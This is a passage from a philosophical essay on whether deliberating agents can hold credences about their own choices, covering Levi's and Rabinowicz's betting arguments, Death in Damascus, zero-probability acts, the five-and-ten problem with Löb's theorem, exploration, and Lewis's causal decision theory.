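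The repaired argument may rule out too much. A bet today on what an agent does tomorrow would also change her motives, so the argument would stop her from assigning probabilities to her later choices, which people often have to predict. In Rabinowicz's example, player X can stop at once and take 9, or continue. If she continues, each player gets 10 if Y also continues and X then continues again, and otherwise both get nothing. X should continue at the start only if she is more than 90 percent confident that both later moves will be made, and one of those moves is her own.

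One could protect such forecasts by supposing that X forgets each bet as soon as she has made it. Then the bet can't influence her later choice, and her fair price measures her credence. This doesn't work for a choice she is making now, since she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore grants that an agent has no ordinary betting rates for her current options, but denies that this means she has no credences in them. When a stranger offers us a bet on a horse, we may suspect that he knows something and become less confident in the horse, but that doesn't mean we had no opinion beforehand. Joyce, replying to Levi in 2002, likewise holds that act credences are hard to measure but not incoherent.

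Rabinowicz describes a way to measure, in principle, an agent's credences about her own acts. Suppose her credence that she will do A is 0.7. She is asked to commit to trading a bet that pays 10 if she does A, with no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. At a price of 6, she would expect to gain 1 by buying and lose 1 by selling. She expects to lose nothing either way only if the price is 7. If she judges a commitment by its lowest expected utility, she will therefore accept only at 7. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about what a commitment will require of them. The method also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under such ignorance, and under Levi's own rule she should refuse.

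The betting argument does succeed against anyone who defines credence by choices among gambles, as Ramsey did. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) compares Ramsey's agent to someone setting a bank of switches, one for each gamble she may accept or decline, whose settings together reveal her credences. If we offer her a bet on how she will set one of the switches, we add a reward to that setting and learn nothing about what she expected. Savage also derives credences from choices, so his theory has the same limitation. But the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts then follows from how these theories define credence. Someone who takes credences as given, or who treats Savage's probability function as a partial model of the agent's opinions, can ignore it.

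### Levi's argument that nothing would be left to choose

Levi also uses bets, but he wants to show that act credences would make the principles of rational choice empty. Suppose the student has a credence that she will study and that it equals her betting rate. Offer her a bet that costs 9 and pays 10 if she studies. She now has four options:

| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 |
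| Don't study | 3 − 9 = −6 | 3 |

She does best by buying the bet and studying. The same is true at any price below 10, and even at 10 she loses nothing by buying if she studies. So her betting rate for studying is 1, and she must be certain that she will study. Levi holds that nobody has an option she is certain she won't take, so studying is her only option, and a rule of choosing the best option excludes nothing. The same would happen in every decision. Levi grants that this isn't a contradiction, but he calls it "death to any non trivial account of rational choice" and gives up act credences to avoid it.

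Rabinowicz replies that Levi is wrong to infer the price of the bet from the student's willingness to buy the bet and study. She may still be unwilling to buy the bet considered by itself. If she has any doubt that she will study, she would be foolish to pay 10 for a chance of getting 10 back. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he isn't sure he will swerve.

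Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise. Buying the bet and studying is one of her four options, and an option is something she is sure she would carry out if she chose it. To consider the bet by itself, she would have to treat her studying as an event she doesn't control. She may well then have a credence that she will study, but she is no longer deliberating about whether to study, as Levi's slogan implies.

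Rabinowicz has a better objection. Suppose the student likes studying at home and studying in the library equally, and that she may bet on either one but not on both. By Levi's reasoning, she should be willing to pay the full stake for a bet on the library, since she can make sure of winning it without doing anything she likes less. The same is true of a bet on studying at home. Her betting rate for each act would then be 1, although she can't do both. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay full price for both bets, and that only the bet on "home or library" has a rate of 1. But she needs to pay for only one, and Levi doesn't explain why his argument stops working when the acts are equally good. The example suggests that a betting rate for one's own act shows what one could make true without loss, which may differ from what one expects to do.

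Levi seems to partly accept this. He says that his argument was always conditional on equating credences with betting rates, and that a betting rate found during deliberation doesn't reveal a degree of belief. He allows that an agent could coherently have credences about her options as long as she doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities, but he thinks they would then be useless. So his conclusion ultimately depends on a claim he shares with Spohn, that act credences serve no purpose.

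### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn's argument for this claim is that the agent "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may", so there is no point in giving that probability a place in the theory. The student's case supports his argument, because her credence that she would study canceled out of the value of studying. Joyce defends act credences but agrees that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

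Joyce nonetheless thinks that the agent needs probabilities for her own acts to see them as under her control. To control whether she studies, she must be certain that she will study given that she decides to. According to Joyce, she can't have this conditional probability and a probability of deciding to study without also having a probability of studying. Liu and Price point out that she could have the conditional probability without a probability of deciding to study, as Ramsey thought, so Joyce's reply works only if there are other reasons to assign her credences about her decisions.

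Rabinowicz has three replies. The first is that a useless credence need not be harmful. The student may have had good evidence an hour ago about how likely she was to study, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine it. The second is that a credence can save effort, since an agent who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option has a reason to spend little time on it. The third is that an agent's credence about what she will do can change which act looks best.

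His example is "Death in Damascus", a case the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus may stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death is waiting for him in one of the two cities, having predicted where he will go, and is usually right. Suppose that Death predicts correctly nine times in ten, and that survival is worth 10 to the man and death 0. If his credence that he will flee is *q*, his credence that Death is in Aleppo is

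0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*

Suppose he leans towards fleeing, with *q* = 0.7. Then his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.66. By the causal rule, fleeing is worth 10 × 0.34 = 3.4 and staying is worth 6.6, so he begins to lean towards staying. But as *q* falls, Death becomes more likely to be in Damascus, and fleeing looks better again.

Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) models deliberation as a process of this sort, in which partly formed intentions develop step by step. Under a simplified rule, the man subtracts the value of staying from the value of fleeing at each step and adds one twentieth of the result to *q*. Starting from 0.7, his credence goes to 0.54, then to 0.508, and settles at 0.5, where both acts are worth 5. If he is hastier and adds one eighth of the difference, his credence alternates forever between 0.7 and 0.3. We couldn't describe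 the difference between these two deliberators without act credences.

Act credences also matter for the decision rule in this case, because the causal expected utilities depend on where the man thinks Death is, and that depends on *q*. In Newcomb's problem the causal theorist could do without such a credence, since taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but in Damascus neither act is better in both states. The evidential expected utilities don't depend on *q*, even though Jeffrey's framework is the one that explicitly includes act credences. Given either act, Death is 0.9 likely to be waiting, so each act is worth 1.

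Rabinowicz reports Spohn's rejoinder that the second and third replies mistake decision theory for a theory of how agents deliberate. This is the distinction between a rule and a procedure. The rejoinder is fair if we only want a standard for assessing choices, though the man in Damascus can't apply the causal standard without some view about where Death is. It doesn't help Demski and Garrabrant, who want to know what Emmy does when she chooses. If act credences belong to the procedure, a theory of embedded agents needs them even if a theory of good choices doesn't.

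Act credences may also bring the two decision rules closer together. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem learns about her own inclinations as she deliberates, so her final choice gives her less and less additional evidence about what is in the box. Suppose the predictor relied only on those inclinations, and once she knows them, she thinks the million has a 0.7 probability of being there whichever choice she makes. Under the evidential rule, taking one box then has an expected value of $700,000 and taking both has an expected value of $701,000, so she takes both, as a causal agent would.

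Huttegger's paper on reconciling the two theories defends a similar result, that they conflict only for agents who expect not to be fully effective. To see why effectiveness might matter, suppose the agent thinks her hand may not follow her decision, and that the predictor may have foreseen the slip. What she does could then be evidence about the box even after she knows all her inclinations. If the probability of the million is 0.7 given that she takes one box and 0.698 given that she takes both, one box is worth $700,000 and two are worth $699,000, and the rules disagree again. Any difference greater than 0.001 would be enough.

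### The cost of having no credence

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues against the ban by considering an agent who obeys it. Suppose the student's credence that she will study is 0.5 at six o'clock, she starts deliberating at seven, and she has decided by eight. Under the ban, her credence disappears at seven and a new one appears at eight. Bayesians usually say that an agent should change her credences only in response to evidence, by conditionalization, which means that her new credence in a proposition is her old credence in it given what she has learned. The student learned nothing at seven that could justify losing her credence.

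The ban is also hard to reconcile with judgments we seem to make while deliberating. A diner choosing between red and white wine surely thinks himself more likely to have red wine than to have red wine and then port, and less likely still to drink a glass of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers becomes more likely to take one of them when the dean adds $10,000 to its salary, even if she is still deliberating. Suppose someone offers an agent, at no charge, a million dollars if a certain proposition is true. She should obviously accept, but if she has no credence in the proposition, the offer has no expected utility for her.

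Because credences are connected, a ban on credences about one's own acts also rules out some credences about other things. Hájek imagines someone who believes that his twin, facing the same decision, will choose as he does. Under the ban, he can't have a credence about his twin's choice while he makes his own. Emmy would be in this position constantly. If Emmy Model 1 knew that Model 2 ran the same program, she couldn't say how likely Model 2 was to press A, although Model 2 is a separate machine in front of her. Her conditional credences about Model 2 would still be enough for the evidential rule, but they wouldn't give her an unconditional credence about what Model 2 will do.

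Liu and Price think that the gaps are less alarming than Hájek suggests. They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is 75 percent confident now, and she has no new figure yet. Any reasoner who needs time to update will have such gaps, just as a mechanical arrivals board shows nothing readable while its flaps are turning. This is a good answer to the complaint that credences can't vanish and reappear, but it doesn't show that they have to vanish. We could equally say that Marple keeps her old credence, marked as under review, until she has finished assessing the evidence.

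### Beliefs, intentions and what is up to us

Liu and Price think this last choice is largely verbal, as is much of the dispute over act credences, including the one between Levi and Joyce. In Joyce's model, the student's confidence in "I decide to study" grows as studying comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain of it. Such a belief makes itself true, so she may adopt it without prior evidence. Joyce infers that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. When Levi says that she can't predict her act, he means that she can't predict it from ordinary evidence, and he doesn't deny that she can form an intention. Joyce counts the student's self-fulfilling confidence as a special kind of belief, whereas Ramsey and Levi count it as an intention.

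Liu and Price find a point on which both sides agree, despite their different wording. They take it from the philosopher Richard Moran's account of transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than searching your mind for a belief. Similarly, you normally answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do, and your decision is the answer. While you do this, you aren't treating yourself as an object to study and predict. Liu and Price regard this as the true core of Levi's slogan.

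The diagnosis is persuasive about Joyce, but the case of the man in Damascus shows that the dispute is not only about terminology. Whatever we call his leaning of 0.7 towards Aleppo, he has to combine it with Death's reliability to get his credence of 0.66 that Death is there. Liu and Price can allow for this because, as they note, forming an intention gives an agent evidence about what she will do. If her deliberation has many steps, she can therefore have credences about her acts between the steps. The ban on such credences then applies only within each step, while she is revising her intention, and a ban that narrow does little harm to Skyrms's models.

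Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, defends a position between Levi's and Hájek's. She borrows from Berislav Marušić the case of someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept 30 percent of her past resolutions to exercise. A second person always keeps her resolutions but has to get her place in the race through a lottery, which she has a 30 percent chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to think about her chances as the second does, because she can decide whether to keep training, while the second can't decide whether she wins the lottery.

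Hájek argued that appeals to free agency prove too much, since onlookers can regard someone as free and still predict what she will do. Vavova replies that an onlooker isn't trying to settle what the runner should do. She allows that the runner can take the 30 percent into account, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can choose a calm month and ask friends for help. On this view, an agent can use a credence about her own success in planning, but she can't let it replace a decision.

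### A line inside the physical world

The arguments for the strong thesis don't justify a general ban on act credences. The betting argument depends on a definition of credence that we can reject. Levi's argument depends either on the same definition or on the claim that act credences serve no purpose, which the Damascus case casts doubt on. The most defensible part of the thesis is that an agent can't settle what to do by predicting it, and this is consistent with Jeffrey's framework.

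But even if the ban were correct, the student would lack credences about her options only while she deliberates. This would separate two ways she can approach the same question, and it would imply nothing about what she is made of. Liu and Price describe two simple machines that choose at random whether to move left or right. One tosses a coin inside itself and can meanwhile estimate how the coin will land. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. The second machine has no credence about its next move while it is choosing, but it is as much a physical object as the first.

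Levi says that Savage's distinction between acts and states restricts which propositions have probabilities in a given decision, rather than dividing things into two kinds. The same proposition may describe an act in one decision and a state in another. At seven o'clock, whether the student studies tonight is an act for her. For her roommate, who is deciding whether to keep quiet, it is a state with a probability, and by tomorrow it will be one for the student too.

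## What happens when an agent can predict her own choice

If the student can have a credence that she will study, that credence could be zero, and Jeffrey's formula then breaks down. Suppose she is certain that she won't study. The proposition that she studies and passes also has a probability of zero, so

P(pass | study) = P(pass and study) / P(study) = 0/0

which is not a number. U(study) fails in the same way, because v(study) and P(study) are both zero.

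Demski and Garrabrant think an embedded agent can easily end up able to predict her own choice. An ideal Bayesian gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if she knows her own program, she knows what it will output. An agent with weaker logical abilities may still work out her own program's output.

### Whether a certain agent still has a choice

Bolker, who proved the main theorem of Jeffrey's framework, did not worry about zero denominators. Herrmann reports that Bolker thought the agent selects the propositions she has preferences about, and that she won't select any that seem impossible to her. On this view, an act with a probability of zero isn't an option, so it doesn't need a value.

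Skyrms reached a similar conclusion by thinking about deliberation. Someone who is absolutely sure what she will do needn't deliberate, and someone who is sure she won't perform a certain act need only consider the others. In Jeffrey's example, a guest who would rather bring red wine than white should be certain that he will bring red, if the choice is entirely in his power. Frederic Schick argued in 1979 that this certainty can come before the agent has decided. If she foresees her options and preferences and believes that she will choose rationally, she can infer her choice in advance, which leaves her nothing to decide. According to Schick, she needn't think herself rational, as long as she has a theory of how she chooses.

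These replies work well only if the agent's certainty comes from comparing the options. A student who has compared studying with not studying and decided to study no longer needs a value for not studying. But suppose Emmy reads her own program and learns that she will press the worse of two buttons. If the better button is therefore not an option, she makes no mistake by pressing the worse one, since it is the best option she has. By the same reasoning, no bad choice that an agent could foresee would count as a mistake, so the theory would not be much use as a standard for judging choices.

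Joyce and Hájek both deny that certainty removes an option. Hájek says that a diner who is certain he will choose the red wine can still choose the white. Joyce says that an agent may have to consider an act she is sure she won't perform, because she could change her mind and so change her evidence. Herrmann objects that this gives the agent a power she is certain she will never use, which breaks his rule that the model should include only what she thinks possible. Even if Joyce and Hájek are right, Jeffrey's formula defines no value for an act with zero probability, so the diner still can't compare the white wine with the red.

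### Conditional probability without division

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each proposed a way to avoid the division. They took conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. For any suitable condition A, the probabilities given A obey the usual laws, A itself has probability 1 given A, and

P(B and C | A) = P(C | A) × P(B | A and C)

An ordinary probability is then a probability given something certain. Since we don't have to divide by P(A) to get P(B | A), it can have a value even when P(A) is zero. For example, if we choose a point at random on a line one unit long, the probability that it is exactly 0.2 or 0.7 is zero. But given that it is one of the two, it is natural to give each a probability of 1/2.

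Schwarz (2018) uses this idea to defend the evidential rule in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They claimed that an evidential agent who is certain she will perform an act must perform it. Schwarz guesses that they relied on two assumptions: that every other act has an undefined value, and that any number is greater than an undefined value. He replies that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued against the first, and that he doesn't know why anyone would accept the second.

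He is right that the value is undefined only if we define conditional probability as a ratio. But the alternative gives an agent very little guidance. Suppose she can take $5 or $10 and is certain that she will take $5. Let *x* be her probability of getting nothing given that she takes the $10. The multiplication law requires

P(takes $10 and gets nothing) = P(takes $10) × *x*

or 0 = 0 × *x*, which is true for every *x*. She can therefore believe that taking the $10 would get her $10, but she can equally well believe that it would get her nothing. If she believes the latter, she takes the $5 and never sees any evidence that she was wrong.

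The problem is worse if she deduces her choice from her program and treats the result as a truth of logic. Taking the $10 is then a contradiction, and under Popper's axioms every proposition has probability 1 given a contradiction. So given that she takes the $10, she is certain both that she gets $10 and that she gets nothing. Rényi does not allow contradictions as conditions, so in his version she again cannot assign the act a value.

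### The five-and-ten problem

The choice between $5 and $10 is known as the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant present it as two short programs, each of which can refer to the code of the other. The universe program, U, pays out whatever the agent takes:

- If A outputs 10, output 10.
- If A outputs 5, output 5.

The agent program, A, tries to find out whether taking 5 is better:

- Search for a long but limited time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs *x*, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
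- If the search finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, output 5.
- Otherwise, output 10.

The program takes 10 unless it can prove that 5 is better. If the search is long enough, it always takes 5, even though 5 isn't better.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

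□(□P → P) → □P

Löb showed that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself.

Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0". The second part looks false, but the program can prove it as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent's search will find a proof of P, in which *x* is 5 and *y* is 0.
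2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5, and so does the universe. The first part of P is therefore true.
3. Since the agent outputs 5, it does not output 10. In formal logic, "if S then T" is false only when S is true and T is false. So "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0" is true, because A doesn't output 10.
4. Both parts of P are therefore true. This shows that if P is provable, then P is true.
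5. Steps 1 to 4 used only the two programs and elementary logic, so the formal system can go through them too. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes 5.

Every step is valid, and everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 10", which follows directly from the code of the universe. The two sentences about taking 10 don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take 10, which is true.

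Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. When a similar mistake occurs in an agent that doesn't use proofs, they call it a spurious counterfactual. In either case, the agent judges an act bad only because she isn't going to perform it. She can't correct the mistake by thinking longer, since a longer search would still find the proof.

### What the result depends on

The agent takes 5 if it finds a proof and 10 if it doesn't, which Demski and Garrabrant admit was "slightly" cheating. An agent that instead looks for any proof of what both acts lead to, shortest first, and takes the better act would take 10, because the straightforward proof is very short.

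However, this success is fragile. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a forum post on a similar agent, describes a universe that performs a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. The straightforward proof has to cover the whole calculation, while the spurious one can skip it and so may be shorter. The agent can also make the right choice by accident. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, a spurious proof might still lead the agent to the smaller sum, which would then be the better choice.

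The result also depends on how long the agent can search for a proof. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "P is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P". This is a fair criticism of the short version, because Löb's original theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, while the agent has limited time. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for agents with limited resources, so the argument can be repaired if the search limit is high enough.

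The same theorem can help an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the bounded version to study a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove, within a given limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program faces a copy of itself and the limit is large enough, each finds the proof and cooperates. Here, too, the sentence they prove is true because they prove it, but the result is better for them. So the agent who takes $5 goes wrong because she treats "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0" as information about what taking 10 would achieve, not because of Löb's theorem.

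The spurious proof also requires a system that can reason about the agent's own code. According to *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, removing that code from the axioms eliminates the proof, but it also brings back a Cartesian barrier by separating the decision process from everything else. The barrier is useful in this case because the agent makes a better choice when she knows less about herself.

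Another remedy, the "chicken rule", leaves the code in place. An agent who proves that she won't perform an act immediately performs it. Suppose that P is provable. The agent can also prove that taking 10 yields 10, so she can prove that she won't take 10. The rule then makes her take it, she gets 10, and P is false. Since a proof of P would no longer make P true, Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In a comment on *Decision Theory*, the online version of that part of the survey, Garrabrant warns that the agent must also draw all the simple consequences of what her search finds. Otherwise, an agent who finds "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" but misses "I take 5" might still complete the spurious proof.

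None of this directly refutes the evidential rule, because the program does not use conditional probabilities. If an agent is certain that she won't take the $10, she is also certain of "if I take the $10, I get nothing", in the logician's sense of "if". But her probability of getting nothing, conditional on taking the $10, need not be 1.

But a version of the problem also arises with probabilities. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) gives the agent a logical inductor, which works like a market where traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose that one trader has most of the money. He bets that the agent will get $5 if she takes the $5, and almost nothing if she takes the $10. The agent consults the market and takes the $5. The trader wins his bet about the $5, and his bet about the $10 is void because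 she didn't take it, so he loses nothing and can do the same next time. The void bet corresponds to the unconstrained number *x*. Garrabrant's construction shows only that this can happen, not that it is likely.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by supposing that her decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function, recommends it. If the function recommends something else, she is supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, and that they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who reasoned this way about Newcomb's problem could conclude that if her procedure recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars.

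Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything so strange when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this situation. Such agents could exist, so this supposition isn't contradictory. It seems contradictory only if she is certain which theory she follows and refuses to set that knowledge aside, and he sees no reason for either.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can reach the right answer by supposing that she is the kind of agent who takes $10. Such agents get $10, so she should take it. People seem to be in a good position to reason this way, because nobody has read her own program and deduced her next choice from it.

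It is harder for Emmy, who may have a printout of her program. If she is certain that it will take the $5, she is certain that she isn't the kind of agent who takes $10, and conditioning on being one means dividing by zero again. She can set aside what she knows about her program, but the evidential rule requires her to use her current credences, which include that knowledge. She also has to decide what else would be different if she took the $10, since agents who take $10 might include both sensible agents and broken ones.

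### A fault in the hardware

Many people respond to these puzzles by saying that no agent can be certain of her own act, because even if she knows her program perfectly, the machine running it might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent who is only 95 percent sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95 percent. A value that is well defined may also be a poor guide to action, as it was when Emmy thought a faulty brain might make her press A.

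Suppose that an agent can go left, which pays 5, or right, which pays 10. She believes that she will always go left unless a cosmic ray damages her circuits. The damage would make her go right and would cost her 100 in other ways. Since she expects to go right only after a fault, the probability of a fault given that she goes right is 1, and

U(left) = 5

U(right) = 10 − 100 = −90

So she goes left, however rare the fault is. Going right would have given her 10 and done no harm, but her belief that only a damaged agent would go right remains true because she acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant say that if this reasoning is why she always goes left, she has gone wrong.

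It wouldn't take much doubt to change her mind. Let *f* be her credence that a fault will send her right, and *d* her credence that she will go right without one. Then

U(right) = 10 − 100 × *f* / (*d* + *f*)

This is greater than 5 if *d* is more than 19 times *f*. If the chance of a fault is one in a million, she needs only a credence of about 20 in a million that she will go right with her circuits intact. With a credence of 100 in a million, going right is worth about 9, so she becomes more confident that she will go right, and the value of going right rises further. She therefore has two stable opinions about herself. Under one, she goes right and expects to do so for good reasons. Under the other, she goes left and expects to go right only if something breaks. Jeffrey's formula works equally well with either opinion.

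Strange beliefs about acts an agent won't take are often harmless. In a comment on *Decision Theory*, Demski imagines someone who knows he will take $10 and thinks he would have to be blind to take $5. The belief is absurd but harmless, because $5 is the worse choice anyway. The agent on the path has the same sort of belief about her better option, so it can harm her.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It never divides by zero, because it gives every finite history some probability. It also treats its actions as evidence, since each action adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. They then considered a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would soon notice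 the pattern, but for some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero.

This result applies only to sequences that no computer could generate, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses the sequence. They don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by following its own policy. If they adjust the agent's probabilities to always add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment. So positive probabilities don't guarantee sensible predictions, but it remains open whether this agent would choose badly.

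In more recent work on learning agents, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents who predict their own actions together with the behavior of everything around them, and who choose evidentially. Such an agent cooperates with a copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma, which Meulemans and colleagues regard as an advantage of treating oneself as part of the world. But, as in the earlier case of a program that plays its own copy, she can reason this way only if she gives cooperating a positive probability.

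### Knowing one's own reasons

Defenders of the evidential rule can reply that the agent on the path is ignoring something she knows. Eells held that a rational agent has beliefs about her own beliefs and desires, and that these can break the evidential link between an act and a bad condition that tends to accompany it. Let R be a description of her reasons, that is, of what she believes and wants as she deliberates. R "screens off" the fault from the act if

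P(fault | right and R) = P(fault | R)

In other words, once she knows her reasons, going right tells her nothing more about whether she has a fault.

Whether this holds depends on how the fault works. Suppose that it works by changing her desires. The damage gives her a passion for the scenery on the right-hand path, and she goes right to see it. She can check whether she has this passion. If she finds that she only wants the larger payment, going right for that reason is no sign of damage. Say that her probability of a fault given R is one in a million, and that a fault would cost her 100 whichever way she went. Then

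U(right, given R) = 10 − 0.0001 = 9.9999

U(left, given R) = 5 − 0.0001 = 4.9999

and she goes right.

Now suppose the fault affects her legs after she has decided. Knowing her reasons doesn't help, because if she has decided to go left and finds herself going right, a fault is the obvious explanation. She can avoid this problem by evaluating the decision instead of the movement. She decides to go right before the fault has any effect, so her decision isn't evidence that her legs are about to fail. Jeffrey similarly suggested that when an act may not succeed, we should treat trying to perform it as the agent's option.

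A more serious difficulty arises if she knows her reasons completely and also knows how she chooses, because she can then work out what she will decide. If she works out that she will decide to go left, her probability of deciding to go right is either zero or due entirely to the chance that a fault will interfere with her reasoning. In the first case she has to divide by zero, and in the second she is back at −90. Skyrms made this point about Eells's theory, saying that it must "walk a tightrope between too much self-knowledge and too little".

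Eells's defence therefore works if the fault influences her choice only through reasons she can observe, and if she has not yet worked out which choice those reasons will lead to. People who are deliberating often meet both conditions, since they usually know what they want before they know what they will do. Schwarz notes that Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical cases in which following the evidential rule seems to be a mistake would have to be highly unusual. But Emmy is unusual in a relevant way, because she can read her own program. She may be no worse off than a person while her calculation is still running. If she learns its result some other way, Eells's defence no longer helps her.

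### Acting at random

An agent could also learn what her acts lead to by trying them. In epsilon-exploration, she takes each available act with some small probability, epsilon, whatever she thinks of it. She now takes the $10 occasionally, so the rich trader in the logical inductor loses its bets about what happens when she does, and she learns to take the $10 except when she explores.

Exploration works only if she can't tell when she is about to explore. Otherwise she could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest. One way to keep her from telling is to have her switch to a different act whenever she becomes too sure of what she will do. Exploration can also be dangerous, because an agent who makes thousands of choices will sometimes explore a disastrous option and may not be able to undo the result.

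A commenter on *Decision Theory* proposed avoiding the danger with infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent would then never really explore, but she would never have to divide by zero either. Garrabrant replied with a case in which she has a twin who runs the same program, and both get nothing if they make different choices. Suppose she ignores any proof about her own choice, because there is always a tiny chance that she will do something else, but accepts a spurious proof that her twin will take $5. Taking $10 would then seem to get her nothing, so she takes $5, and her twin does the same. The commenter answered that the twin's choice should also have a tiny chance of going the other way. That seems right, but it means that she has to recognize every copy of her program and can't apply the fix only to her own choice.

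Even real exploration can mislead her, because doing something at random may have different results from doing it regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read her program and wants to hire someone who would not steal even if she could get away with it. Suppose that a shift pays 10 and that the goods she guards are worth 20 to her. She is normally honest, so she gets the job, and one night she explores by stealing. She gets 30 for that shift and concludes that stealing is better. But she got 30 only because she is normally honest. If she made it her policy to steal, the interviewer would see this in her program and not hire her, and she would get nothing.

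Garrabrant describes a similar problem with a predictor who knows only as much as the agent does. Suppose the agent gets whichever sum she takes, $5 or $10, plus $100 if the predictor expected her to take the $5. If she regularly took the $5, she would get $105. But the predictor can't tell when she will explore, so when she does, the prediction is the same whichever sum she takes. The $10 therefore always looks $5 better. She learns to take it, the predictor comes to expect this, and she ends up with $10.

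Causal decision theorists would not count this as a failure, for the same reason that they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The case of the security guard should trouble them more, because adopting a policy of stealing would itself cause the interviewer to reject her. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant says that giving an agent a truly private source of randomness amounts to giving her the causal rule. A random device sets her act from outside her reasoning while the rest of the world stays the same, and she sees what follows.

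## How causal decision theory varies the act and holds the rest fixed

An agent who follows the causal rule imagines changing her act and whatever it would bring about, while leaving everything else as it was. This is very like imagining Garrabrant's random device. The second of the five claims is a complaint about this method. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what "everything else" includes and whether it can stay the same while the act changes.

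### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

The philosopher David Lewis gave the causal rule its best-known form in 1981. He divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, treat a dependency hypothesis as a set of conditionals, one for each option. Newcomb's problem has two:

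- If she took one box she would get nothing, and if she took both she would get $1,000.
- If she took one box she would get $1,000,000, and if she took both she would get $1,001,000.

If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the value of an act A is

U(A) = the sum over K of P(K) × u(A and K)

The evidential rule would use P(K | A) instead of P(K). Huttegger explains that Lewis can use the unconditional probability because each K contains every relevant causal link between the agent's acts and their outcomes.

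The three states in the student's repaired table were dependency hypotheses. One of them, "pass only if she studies", seemed a strange kind of fact, but Lewis also allows a dependency hypothesis to specify only chances. The student could have a single hypothesis, that her chance of passing would be 0.9 if she studied and 0.3 if she didn't. The two acts would then have the same values as before, 8 and 3.

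When the agent compares the two acts, she holds her credence in each K fixed. The Ks cover much about herself, including her memories, habits and health. How tired she will be tomorrow is also a fact about her, but it varies with the act. Lewis therefore separates what her choice affects from what it doesn't, and facts about the agent fall on both sides. A purely physical agent could accept this division, since her choice's inability to change last night is no more mysterious than a falling stone's. So far, holding K fixed commits her only to a claim about causation.

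Holding the rest fixed can even help an embedded agent. One agent believed that she would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits, so she valued going right at −90, although it would have yielded 10. Under the causal rule, her credence in the damage stays at one in a million whichever way she imagines going, so she goes right for the larger payoff.

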